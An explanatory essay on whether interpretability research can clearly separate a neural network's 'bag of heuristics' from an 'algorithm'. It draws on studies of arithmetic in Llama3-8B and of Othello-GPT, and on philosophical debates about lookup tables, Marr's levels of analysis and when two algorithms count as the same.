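# Is the contrast between heuristic ensembles and algorithms well defined?

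## What do researchers mean by a "bag of heuristics" and by an "algorithm"?

A "bag of heuristics" is one proposed explanation of how a neural network produces its answers. A heuristic here is a simple rule that applies to some inputs and pushes the output toward an answer without guaranteeing it. The network contains many such rules, adds up their effects in no particular order, and outputs the answer with the most support. Researchers usually contrast this with an algorithm, which is a finite procedure built from stated basic steps, like the column subtraction taught at school. Networks of the two kinds could give the same answers to every question tested so far.

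The contrast comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. It seems to matter because someone who knows that a network runs a correct subtraction procedure has more reason to trust it on sums nobody has tested than someone who knows only that it holds a few thousand rules of thumb. In 2024, two teams studied transformers, the type of network behind language models, and each reported a bag of heuristics, one in arithmetic and the other in the board game Othello. Both teams used "algorithm" for what they had not found, without defining the word.

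### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in some models, whole numbers). It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. The model computes these scores through a series of layers; Llama3-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 32. The model keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer reads the list and adds to its values. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one position to another, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the other main part, uses thousands of neurons to process one position at a time.

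A neuron in this sense is a single number, its activation. The activation rises when the running list matches a certain pattern of weights, and the higher it rises, the more of another fixed pattern the layer adds back to the list. If hₙ is the activation of neuron n and vₙ is the pattern attached to it, then

MLP output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_N v_N

In every transformer, on every task, the contributions of the neurons in a layer add together, and the order of the terms makes no difference, whatever the neurons compute.

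A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this number is even". It is usually a direction in the network's activity, which may be one neuron or a mixture of many. A circuit is the subset of components that carries out a given task. Researchers find circuits mostly by changing components and observing how the model's behavior changes. In an ablation, they switch a component off, or hold it at its average value, and see what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they replace a component's activation with the one it had on another input and check whether the answer shifts toward the answer for that input. The faithfulness of a circuit is the share of the full model's performance that it reproduces when everything outside it is held at its average value. High faithfulness shows that researchers have found the right components, but not what those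 components do.

### Arithmetic in Llama3-8B

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic with a robust algorithm or from memory, and concluded that they do neither. They tested four open pretrained models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) with no extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt had four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign, with numbers from 0 to 300. Llama3-8B, the main subject, got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right. Pythia and GPT-J got 43% and 37% right overall. The Llama models read any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so 226 is one symbol, with no separate digits to carry or borrow.

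The search for the circuit began with activation patching on 100 prompts per operator, all of which the model could already answer. Very few attention heads turned out to matter. Six were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication took twenty. Most of the MLP layers mattered. To check the result, the team computed

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

where NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, c is the circuit, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component held at its average. F is 1 for a circuit that does as well as the whole model and 0 for one that does no better than the averages. The circuit scored 0.96 on average over the four operators.

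A second step narrowed the search to neurons. Simple classifiers could read the correct answer from the model's activity only at the last position and only from layer 16 onward, so the later MLP layers had to be writing it there. For each operator, about 200 neurons in each of these 16 layers (roughly 1.5% of the total) were enough for high faithfulness, or 3,200 neurons altogether. About 45% of the important neurons for any one operator matter only for that operator.

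The team then drew a map for each neuron, with one operand along each axis and the activation shown as brightness. Many maps showed recognizable patterns. Some neurons respond when an operand or the result falls in a certain range. Others respond to a remainder (such as numbers that leave 2 when divided by 5) or a pattern of digits (such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place), and a few respond when the two operands are equal. Another type, found only in division, promotes a small set of unrelated results.

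An automatic procedure matched neurons to these types. For a rule that covers k prompts, the procedure takes the k prompts on which the neuron contributes most and calculates what fraction of them the rule covers. A fraction of 0.6 or more counts as a match. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons implement at least one heuristic, though the researchers chose the types and the threshold. A neuron can match several rules. One addition neuron in layer 31 matched "result from 240 to 270", "result from 250 to 300" and "result with 5 in the tens place", and the ten number tokens it promotes most are the numbers from 250 to 259.

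### Working through "226 − 68 ="

Nikankin and colleagues use the prompt "226 − 68 =" as their running example. The first MLP layer processes each operand separately and adds information about it. One neuron there responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another responds to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads, in layers 2, 15 and 16, then copy the operator, the second operand and the first operand to the position of the equals sign. The copies carry information only about those single tokens. Performance stayed the same when the researchers removed everything the heads could have picked up from earlier positions, so the model has not yet combined the two numbers at this point.

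The combining happens in the later MLP layers. Neuron 12,439 of layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the tokens in that range. Plotted over operand pairs, its activations form a diagonal band that includes 226 − 68 and 250 − 92. Nikankin and colleagues call this a direct heuristic because it depends on both operands and promotes results. Indirect heuristics depend on one operand, for instance on whether the first number is even, and often write information for later layers to use.

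No single neuron needs to pick out 158, because a sum of contributions can do it. In a toy example with three rules of the reported types, each rule gives one point to every result it supports. One rule supports results from 150 to 180, another supports results that end in 8, and a third supports results that leave a remainder of 2 after division by 3.

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 after division by 3 | Total |
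|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 160 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only 158 gets all three points. Without the remainder rule, it would tie with 168 and 178. Llama3-8B has far more rules than this, and they differ in strength and sometimes fail to fire when they should, so removing one type ought to lower accuracy without eliminating it.

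That is roughly what the ablations showed. The team switched off all the neurons of one heuristic, then retested the model on 100 prompts to which the heuristic applied and 100 to which it did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on the prompts where it applied, and generally fell less on the others. In another experiment, the researchers started from a single prompt, listed the heuristics that should apply to it, and removed the neurons that best matched them. Accuracy dropped much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. These results are good evidence that the neurons matter on the prompts that fit their labels, but weaker evidence against an algorithm, because the parts of an algorithm can also matter more for some inputs than for others.

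The team compared 50 sums the model got wrong with 50 it got right. The wrong answers had more heuristic neurons associated with them on average, but those neurons' combined contribution to the logit of the correct answer was slightly lower. The errors therefore seem to come from heuristics that fire weakly or fail to fire, and adding more heuristics would not obviously help.

The rules also did not replace an earlier method. Pythia-6.9B's developers published snapshots of its training, so the team could follow the neurons from step 23,000, the earliest snapshot with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each intermediate snapshot, the neurons that lasted to the end accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

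Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism "somewhere in the middle" between an algorithm and memorization. Each neuron acts as a memorized rule, but the rules cover far more sums than a stored list of answers of the same size would. They add that models that process numbers digit by digit might work differently. Other researchers have since interpreted addition in language models in other ways.

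### Othello

Nikankin and colleagues cite a study of Othello-GPT as concurrent work. Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. Earlier experiments had shown that simple classifiers can recover the state of the board from the network's activity, and that editing this internal board changes the moves it predicts. Those experiments did not explain how the network computes the board from the list of moves, or the legal moves from the board.

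The legal moves are the better-understood half. In Othello, a player may take an empty square if a straight line of the opponent's pieces runs from it to one of the player's own. For example, if the opponent holds squares F1 and E1 and the player holds D1, G1 is legal. The 2024 team counted 1,036 such patterns, between 15 and 18 for each square, and looked for neurons that detect them. They gave each neuron an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and lower if the neuron fires without a pattern or misses one. Across 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 as detectors of a group of patterns. Neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 that each served a single square covered 75.2% of all patterns at that threshold and 90.6% at a threshold of 0.9.

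Ablation showed that these detectors play a modest causal role. Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of the other squares by 0.03%. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability of its move by 15%, so those neurons suppress moves.

The team had less evidence about how the network gets from the moves to the board state. They worked out one rule in detail. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its estimate of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". The rule is often right, and later layers tend to correct it when it is wrong. Based on this rule and on how the internal board wavers from layer to layer, the researchers' best guess was that the network uses a bag of heuristics, many such rules that add up to the board state. They said they could not exclude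 a single succinct algorithm running alongside the rules.

### The word "heuristic" elsewhere

The contrast between heuristics and algorithms sounds odd in computer science, where a heuristic is a kind of algorithm. The mathematician George Pólya used the word "heuristic" in 1945 for the study of how people solve problems, and early artificial intelligence researchers adopted it for programs that search. For example, a chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end, so it scores positions with a rough formula, which programmers call a heuristic, and examines the promising ones first. The program is still an algorithm, because it has instructions for every step and it halts.

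Psychologists do contrast heuristics with algorithms. Lancaster University's *Heuristic* (2019), an entry in a psychology glossary, defines the term as a rule of thumb for reaching a judgment "without resorting to an algorithm or formal reasoning". But the distinction is hard to maintain even in psychology, because one of the field's best-studied heuristics, Gerd Gigerenzer's "take the best", is a short, ordered, finite procedure. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person goes through the available clues in order of reliability, stops at the first one on which the cities differ, and chooses the city it favors. This heuristic also has little in common with a bag, since a single clue determines the choice, whereas in Llama3-8B all the active rules contribute to the answer.

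Much of the confusion comes from the word "algorithm", which has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, an algorithm is any procedure whose instructions determine what to do next at each moment, so everything a computer runs is an algorithm, including heuristics. In the narrow sense, an algorithm must also guarantee the right answer, and a heuristic is a procedure that does not. *Do Heuristics Exhaust the Methods of Discovery?*, a conference paper in the philosophy of science, grew out of a conflict between these senses. It defines algorithmic discovery as discovery by an effective procedure, one a machine could carry out in finitely many steps. An anonymous reviewer remarked that a more common name for this "would be heuristics". The paper then treats "heuristic" as a family-resemblance concept, meaning that its cases overlap in various ways but have no single trait common to all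 of them.

Philosophers of cognitive science have objected that the narrow sense works only where a right answer exists. Chess has right answers, at least in principle, because the game is finite. Deciding whether to take a job does not, so every procedure for deciding counts as a heuristic, and calling one a heuristic is uninformative. Most of what a language model does is closer to the job decision, because an ordinary paragraph has no single correct continuation. Sums and Othello moves do have correct answers, which is partly why they are convenient places to look for an algorithm.

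Writers on neural networks have not consistently distinguished the two terms either. Gokhale (2023), in *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, describes training as a series of moves from one "heuristic model" to another. He defines a heuristic model as an algorithm, a finite sequence of formulas that yields a probability distribution over outputs for every possible input. He chose "heuristic" to signal that a network can follow a logical procedure without understanding the truths behind it. In one of his examples, a small network learned a form of addition in which numbers wrap around after a fixed maximum, as on a clock. It first memorized its training examples and later learned a mathematical method that works for all inputs. Gokhale considers the network to have had a heuristic model at both stages, with the two models differing in how often they would give wrong answers.

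### Several contrasts under one name

A bag of heuristics running on a computer is an algorithm in the broad sense, so the 2024 claims must use "algorithm" in a narrower sense. Nikankin and colleagues write of "robust" and "generalizable" algorithms, and contrast a "single, cohesive algorithm" with an "unordered combination" of heuristics. The Othello team meant an algorithm with a short description. These are different requirements, and the contrast between heuristics and algorithms involves at least five oppositions.

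The most obvious difference between an algorithm and a bag of heuristics is length. The rule for a legal Othello move fits in a sentence, while a list of 1,036 patterns runs to pages. The sentence is shorter partly because it uses phrases like "straight line", which someone would have to define for a machine that starts with no information about the board.

Algorithms and bags of heuristics may also differ in the range of inputs they can handle. Column subtraction works for numbers of any size, while a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with 900 − 20. But column subtraction should be compared with the whole bag, which covers much more than any single rule in it. The arithmetic study tested accuracy only on operands up to 300, so those tests don't show how well the bag handles larger numbers.

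Being exact is different from working on a wide range of inputs, although the word "robust" is often used for both. Llama3-8B gets one multiplication in six wrong. Othello-GPT's top prediction is an illegal move only about once in 10,000 tries, and a network that knew the board and detected all 1,036 patterns perfectly would never err. Nikankin and colleagues grant that heuristics would be enough to predict legal moves robustly. Conversely, the standard fast tests for large prime numbers have a tiny built-in chance of error, but they are still called algorithms.

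The word "bag" most directly implies a lack of unity, meaning that the rules are unrelated and combined in no particular order. The indirect heuristics in Llama3-8B fit this description badly because they prepare information that later neurons use, which is a kind of order. An algorithm can also lack a fixed order. For example, election officials can count ballots in any sequence and get the same total.

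Finally, the word "algorithm" may suggest a series of steps in which each depends on the result of the one before, as borrowing in one column of a subtraction can depend on the column to its right. In a transformer, the neurons within a layer all work at once, and the number of layers is fixed. A human player updates the board after every move. Othello-GPT cannot do this in the obvious way, because it finishes computing the board for one move only in a late layer, and the earlier layers that compute the board for the next move cannot use that result. One reader of the study pointed this out and doubted that a feasible "more algorithmic" solution existed for a transformer of that shape. If he was right, we can learn about transformers in general from the lack of a step-by-step procedure, but rather little about what Othello-GPT in particular learned.

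A short, general procedure can still make mistakes, and an exact one can be a long, unordered list. Researchers who call a network a bag of heuristics usually have evidence on one or two of these points and use the phrase to imply the rest. That would be harmless if the oppositions went together in real networks, so that a mechanism that resembled an algorithm in one respect reliably did so in the others. It remains to be settled whether they do, and whether any of them is a property of the network itself or each depends on the range of inputs, the units and the descriptive language a researcher chooses.

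## Can every algorithm be rewritten as a list of cases?

Any algorithm that eventually gives an answer for every input in a finite set can be rewritten as a list of cases for that set. Running it once on each input and recording the answers produces a lookup table that always gives the same answers as the algorithm. If the algorithm uses random numbers, the table must treat them as part of the input.

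If X is the set of inputs and P is the procedure, the table is

T = { (x, P(x)) : x in X }

The list has one entry per input, so if there are N inputs and each answer takes b bits, the answers take N × b bits altogether.

Many other lists of cases lie between the original procedure and the full table. Each one divides the inputs into groups and has a rule for each group that gives the same answers as P on that group. The rule's answers for other inputs don't matter. For addition, one rule might cover every sum in which a number is 0 (the answer is the other number), and another might cover sums of two equal numbers (double either one). With a single group, the list is the original procedure, and with one input per group it is the table. Even ten inputs can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

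A table also fits the description of a bag of heuristics. Each row can become a rule that gives one point to its answer when its input appears and does nothing otherwise. For any input, exactly one rule fires, its answer gets the most points, and the order of the rules makes no difference. These rules are far narrower than the ones Nikankin and colleagues reported in Llama3-8B, but the phrase "many rules whose contributions add up" doesn't exclude them.

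Language models meet the proof's condition of having finitely many possible inputs, because they have a finite vocabulary and read a limited number of tokens at once. A model that reads up to 8,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can receive more than 10^40,000 different prompts, which is a huge but finite number. Column addition for numbers of any length cannot be rewritten as a finite table, because it has infinitely many possible inputs.

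### Adding two numbers from 0 to 999

A table can list every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999. There are 1,000 choices for each number, so the table has 1,000,000 entries. The largest sum is 1,998, which takes 11 bits because ten bits only reach 1,023. The table therefore takes up 11 million bits, a little under 1.4 megabytes, and gives every answer in one step.

Column addition works through the digits from right to left. In 478 + 256, the first column is 8 + 6 = 14, so one writes 4 and carries 1. The second is 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so one writes 3 and carries 1 again. The third is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 734.

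Most adults know 8 + 6 from memory, so column addition contains a table of stored cases. The table has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries, one for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1. Each entry holds a digit to write (4 bits) and a carry to pass on (1 bit), so the whole table takes 1,000 bits, and the method uses it three times.

Computers usually add in binary, where each digit is 0 or 1 and 999 takes ten digits. The table for one column then has only eight rows, each with one bit to write and one to carry. The whole table holds 16 bits and is used ten times. A short rule also gives all eight rows. The bit to write is 1 if an odd number of the three incoming digits are 1, and the bit to carry is 1 if at least two are.

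All three methods store cases, but they differ in how often they use each one. Column addition uses the same entry for 8 + 6 in the units, the tens and the hundreds. The full table has no such entry, so it stores the result of 8 + 6 separately in each of the 10,000 sums whose last digits are 8 and 6. The full table can also be described as column addition with only one column, in a number system that has 1,000 digits instead of ten.

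In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque imagines a person who can't add sitting in a room, receiving lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and following a book of instructions. Book A is a full table with 10^200 entries, too many for a universe like ours to hold. Book B is a pamphlet with a 10 × 10 table of digit sums and four short procedures for using it. Book C relies on a device that stores the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers. Book D works like Book B but uses a 100 × 100 table. In Levesque's view, someone who learned B, C or D would really be adding, only in a different number base, while someone using Book A would only be looking up answers.

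Levesque then supposes that the room only ever has to add two ten-digit numbers. The person could do this with a single use of the device from Book C, and Levesque would no longer call that adding. The same stored table counts as part of an addition procedure when the person has to apply it repeatedly and combine the results, but as mere lookup when one use is enough. He explains that the repeated procedure extends easily to longer lists. This makes the verdict depend on sums that nobody in the room has to do.

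### What the rewriting keeps and what it changes

The rewriting keeps the function, meaning the output for each input in the chosen set. Philosophers call a description extensional if it concerns only that function, and intensional if it also concerns the process that produces the outputs. The three ways of adding are extensionally identical on numbers from 0 to 999, so someone asking for sums could not tell them apart, except perhaps by how long each took.

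Rewriting an algorithm as a list of cases does change the process. Adding 478 + 256 by columns produces a carry of 1 partway through, which someone watching could see and interfere with, whereas looking up the answer involves no carry.

Altering one entry also has different effects in different tables. A misprint in the full table's entry for 478 + 256 makes one sum in a million wrong. If the misprint is instead in the column table's entry for 8 + 6 with no incoming carry, so that the person writes 5 instead of 4 but carries correctly, it affects 10,000 sums through the units column, 5,500 through the tens and 5,050 through the hundreds. Because 45 sums use the entry twice, the total is 20,505. In binary, a wrong digit in the row for 1 + 1 with no incoming carry makes at least 250,000 sums wrong, since it affects every sum of two odd numbers.

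| Method | Stored cases | Bits stored | Uses per sum | Sums spoiled by one misprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 1,000,000 | 11,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Column addition | 200 | 1,000 | 3 | 20,505 (8 + 6, no carry) |
| Binary addition | 8 | 16 | 10 | At least 250,000 (1 + 1, no carry) |

The sizes leave out the instructions for using each table, which a formal measure of description length would have to include.

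Reuse also comes in degrees. A programmer could give each column its own copy of the digit table, for a total of 500 entries because the units column never receives a carry. A misprint in one copy would affect only that column. A transformer might have to work this way. It applies the same neurons at every position in the text, but only once per position in each pass. If 478 is a single token, the model therefore can't send the three digits through the same neurons one after another. It would need separate neurons for each column, and a researcher who found them could easily record several hundred unrelated rules.

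### A machine that converses by lookup

Philosophers debated this kind of rewriting long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Their example was the Turing Test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and tries to tell which is which. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass an hour-long test by lookup alone.

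Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in an hour. Block imagined a large team of programmers who keep every string that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly, and a machine that stores these conversations. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He argued that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, and that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation while only one of them was intelligent.

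Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report a consensus among philosophers that the machine, now known as "Blockhead", would not be intelligent. They suggest treating the claim that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis, and argue that it is false because the models can blend patterns from their training data into new text.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) disagrees with Block and argues his case by rewriting a program one step at a time. The program models Aunt Bertha's mind. It repeatedly reads a message, works out a reply from what Bertha knows, and updates her knowledge. McDermott estimates that, with some limits on length and vocabulary, the judge could type about 10^367 different messages in a turn. A programmer could replace the instruction to read a message with a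 separate branch for each possible message. The message in each branch is fixed, so the programmer can work out the reply ahead of time and store it. Doing the same for each later turn eventually removes the loop and leaves a list of "if" statements equivalent to Block's table, with about 10^17,500 entries.

Each step resembles what compilers, the programs that translate and speed up other programs, routinely do on a smaller scale. McDermott finds no step at which the program would plausibly stop being intelligent, and concludes that the table would have whatever mental states the original program had.

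It is a good challenge, but the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't make the two ends alike. No particular hair's loss makes someone bald, yet bald people still differ from people with hair. McDermott's own example contains such a difference. The original program stores once that Bertha's husband is called Herb, and uses that fact whenever it is relevant. After the rewriting, the fact is no longer stored separately, and the name is repeated across the table's replies. To give Bertha a different husband, a programmer would have to change one line of the original program, but an astronomical number of entries in the table.

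Conversely, each trick for shrinking the table brings it closer to an ordinary program. Block suggested that a collection of tricks might make his machine small enough to build without making it any smarter. McDermott replies that such tricks are hard to tell from ordinary programming. If a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat it, a pure table needs a separate set of branches for every possible name. A single storage slot for the name merges these branches, but a program with such a slot is no longer a pure list of stored replies.

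### How fast the table grows

Block himself raised the objection that nobody could build his machine. He roughly estimated that an hour's conversation would require 10^1,500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was disputing a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. Shieber examined the physical limits in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) by calculating how much information space and time could store and transmit. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports his finding that a memorizing machine could pass a test of a few seconds at most.

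The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), is interested in how the table's size grows, but he first grants that the table exists. If a conversation between two people is limited to a generous 10^20 bits, a finite table can list every possible history of what they have said so far, along with what the second person would do next. A computer could in principle follow this table, so anyone who thinks that computers could never pass the Turing Test needs an argument about resources. Aaronson's main target is the mathematician Roger Penrose, who had argued that human mathematicians can do things no computer can, but did not give an argument about resources.

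The table's weakness is that it grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, since every additional bit doubles the number of histories. An efficient program's resources would grow only polynomially, for example in proportion to the length or its square. Some critics of the lookup example also say that a compact program would have to represent concepts and reason, so it might really understand the conversation where a table would not. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting because it would give a distinction from computer science a role in the philosophy of mind, but he declines to take a side.

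The two methods of adding numbers differ clearly in how they scale. A full table for two n-digit numbers has 10^(2n) entries, so each extra digit makes it 100 times larger. Column addition uses the same 200 entries for numbers of any length, with one more lookup for each extra digit.

A growth rate is defined over a series of tasks of increasing size, but researchers usually test a network on a single range of inputs. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers from 0 to 300. That gives 90,601 possible additions with answers of at most 600, and a complete table of the answers would take about 113 kilobytes. Llama3-8B, with about eight billion adjustable weights, is too small to contain a table of all possible conversations, but it could easily hold a table of these sums.

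Block had also considered building growth into the definition of intelligence, so that it would mean giving sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. He pointed out that this definition already concerns what happens inside the system, as he had argued it should. He also found it ambiguous. Some version of his machine might qualify if the system only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over. But if the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also rely on methods that explode on large enough problems. A definition of "algorithm" based on growth has the same difficulty with a network that handles sums up to 300, because the network may never face a problem large enough for the growth to matter.

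### The "heuristics hypothesis"

The rewriting argument came up again in 2024, when a writer on an online forum about AI safety proposed a "heuristics hypothesis", that neural networks consist only of heuristics. The post defined a heuristic as a simple, local function that a network learns from its training data, and it counted lookups as examples. Heuristics in later layers could use the outputs of earlier ones. The writer acknowledged that the hypothesis's main weakness is that practically anything can be decomposed into an unlimited number of heuristics, so the hypothesis is compatible with anything a future system might do.

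A critic replied that this made the hypothesis unfalsifiable, and so not an explanation, even if it felt like one. The author answered that the hypothesis also made a testable claim, that people would be able to understand the heuristics. The critic didn't see why that should follow, since a logic gate, one of the tiny switches in a computer chip, is easy to understand, but a computer built from enough of them is not. The author thought that automated tools would help and that nobody would need to understand so many heuristics at once.

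Another exchange in the thread concerned a mechanism that fits both labels. A commenter cited a study of how well GPT-4 decodes shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model did better on short shifts than on long ones, apart from a peak at 13, the shift people use most often. The commenter took the advantage on short shifts as a sign of noisy step-by-step reasoning. The person who proposed the hypothesis suggested instead that the model has heuristics that move a letter by one place and can chain only a limited number of them. But a table of 26 one-place moves, applied repeatedly, is also an algorithm for the cipher. That person accepted that it might count as one and saw nothing wrong with that.

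One comment suggested making the hypothesis more specific by limiting what counts as a heuristic. Each heuristic might depend on fewer than five heuristics below it, affect fewer than five above it, take in and give out at most 30 bits, and make sense without reference to more than four others in the same layer. The model might have fewer than 50 layers of heuristics. The author agreed that such limits would make the claim stronger, but wanted more experiments before choosing any.

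The limits would make the hypothesis testable, since a network whose parts all depended on one another would violate them, but they don't separate bags of heuristics from algorithms. In the full table for numbers up to 999, a row needs 20 bits to recognize its two numbers, outputs 11, and depends on no other row. One step of column addition takes two digits and a carry, outputs a digit and a carry, and depends only on the step before it. Both satisfy the limits, which distinguish systems with fairly independent parts from systems whose parts depend heavily on one another, and a good algorithm often has independent parts.

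The rewriting argument rules out any definition that requires only that a suitable list exist. If a network were a bag of heuristics whenever some set of rules reproduced its outputs, every network would be one, and so would a pocket calculator. The broad sense of "algorithm" doesn't help separate the two categories either, because finding a row in a table and reading off the answer is also a finite procedure.

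This argument doesn't apply to stricter definitions, which might limit the number of rules or require each rule to match a part of the network that researchers can locate and switch off. The arithmetic study has evidence of both kinds, since it found far fewer important neurons than the 90,601 possible additions and tested their roles by ablation. Those results don't follow from the existence of a lookup table. But column addition with a separate copy of its table for each column would also have a few hundred parts, each of which would matter for only some sums.

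## Can a system be a set of rules at one level of analysis and an algorithm at another?

A system can be a set of rules at one level of analysis and an algorithm at another, as an old mechanical cash register shows. It has a row of wheels with the digits 0 to 9 on each rim, and entering a price turns each wheel forward by the matching digit. Whenever a wheel passes from 9 to 0, a peg on it moves the wheel to its left forward one place. A mechanic could accurately describe what every part does with a list of local rules, such as "when the units wheel passes 9, move the tens wheel one place", and a shop assistant watching the digits could just as accurately say that the machine does column addition.

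The neuroscientist David Marr used a cash register to explain his three levels of analysis in *Vision* (1982). The computational level concerns what a system computes and why. A cash register adds, and Marr connected the rules of addition with what shoppers would consider a fair bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents numbers and which steps turn the prices into a total. It could use decimal digits and carry from right to left, or use binary. The implementation level concerns the parts that carry out those steps, such as wheels or transistors. Marr remarked that a child adding on paper might use the same algorithm as the supermarket's register, despite the very different hardware.

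Someone may understand the top and bottom levels of a system without understanding the middle one. They may know that a chess program is designed to win, and be able to inspect every transistor in its computer, without realizing that it searches only three moves ahead. An opponent who knew this could prepare a threat that takes four moves.

### Which level the claim belongs to

The arithmetic study by Nikankin and colleagues has findings at more than one level. Llama3-8B's accuracy concerns what the model computes, while the finding that a small share of its neurons is enough for arithmetic concerns implementation. The conclusion that the model uses a bag of heuristics and no algorithm belongs to the level between these two, because it describes the steps from the two numbers to the answer.

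The researchers reached that conclusion by labeling neurons. With a label like "result from 150 to 180", they treat one part of the network as one rule in the procedure. This needs an argument, because a system whose parts each follow a narrow rule can still run an algorithm as a whole. In the cash register, each peg follows a separate rule, but the carry is a single step that the machine repeats in every column, and a list with one entry per peg doesn't show that repetition.

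Three levels are also too few for most machines. An electronic cash register adds prices by adding columns, adds columns by combining binary digits, and combines binary digits by switching transistors. Column addition is the machine's method for adding prices, but it is also a task for the binary circuits. The phrase "the algorithmic level" therefore doesn't specify which steps a claim is about.

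### Primitive operations

Zenon Pylyshyn, a philosopher and psychologist, tried to make this precise in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). He called two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm. Strong equivalence only makes sense relative to a set of primitive operations, the steps a system performs without breaking them down further. He called these operations, together with the memory and control that support them, the functional architecture. Two systems run the same algorithm if a single program for one such architecture describes both.

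Memory lookup illustrates what the architecture contributes. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, moves along a tape one square at a time, so it generally takes longer to find an item when the tape holds more of them. A machine that can jump straight to a numbered location may take the same time however much it stores. A programmer can make the tape machine imitate the jump, but it then takes many steps to do what the other machine does in one, and the two are not running the same algorithm in Pylyshyn's sense.

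Pylyshyn thought that the human mind has a particular architecture that psychologists have to discover, so they can't pick the primitives to suit themselves. Response times are one source of evidence, because people who use an algorithm should take longer on problems that require more of its steps. He also argued that an operation isn't primitive if it changes in a sensible way when a person's beliefs or goals change.

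These tests are hard to apply to a transformer. A mechanical register may take longer to add 999 + 1 than 111 + 111, because the carry has to travel through every wheel. Llama3-8B passes each token through the same 32 layers whatever the sum, so the time it takes to produce a one-token answer gives no information about its internal steps.

The model's designers chose its basic operations, but those don't help much in deciding whether it uses rules or an algorithm. The model performs roughly eight billion multiplications per token in a fixed order, and every transformer of the same design runs this program with different stored numbers. If the basic operation is instead a neuron that responds to a pattern, the later part of the arithmetic circuit is a list of about 3,200 rules. If it is a whole layer, the circuit is a short sequence of steps with no separate rules. Nikankin and colleagues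 chose neurons, and their evidence counts most directly against an algorithm whose steps are single neurons.

### When two programs are the same algorithm

The greatest common divisor of 252 and 105, the largest whole number that divides both, is 21. Euclid's algorithm finds it by dividing the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until nothing is left. Dividing 252 by 105 leaves 42, dividing 105 by 42 leaves 21, and dividing 42 by 21 leaves nothing, so the answer is 21. Someone who can't divide can replace these three divisions with six subtractions. Taking 105 from 252 twice leaves 42, taking 42 from 105 twice leaves 21, and taking 21 from 42 twice leaves nothing.

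Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, used the subtraction and division versions of Euclid's method to argue that the question in their title has no general answer. They were responding to the logician Richard Shore, who had asked for a precise definition of when two programs for the same function, perhaps in different languages, express the same algorithm and when they express different ones. There are reasons to call the two versions different. Subtraction is slower, suits children who haven't learned division, and takes several steps to do what division does in one. But mathematicians call both Euclid's algorithm, even though Euclid described the subtraction version and modern textbooks usually give the division version.

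The details of a low-level description can accidentally determine which algorithm a program implements. Suppose a Turing machine represents each number as a row of marks, with five marks for 5. The natural way to divide on such a machine is to subtract repeatedly, so a programmer who set out to write the division version of an algorithm would end up with the subtraction version. Blass and colleagues add that it is hard, and may be impossible, to recover the algorithm a programmer had in mind from a Turing machine program. Researchers who start from a network's weights face a similar problem, and they can't assume that anyone had an algorithm in mind for the network.

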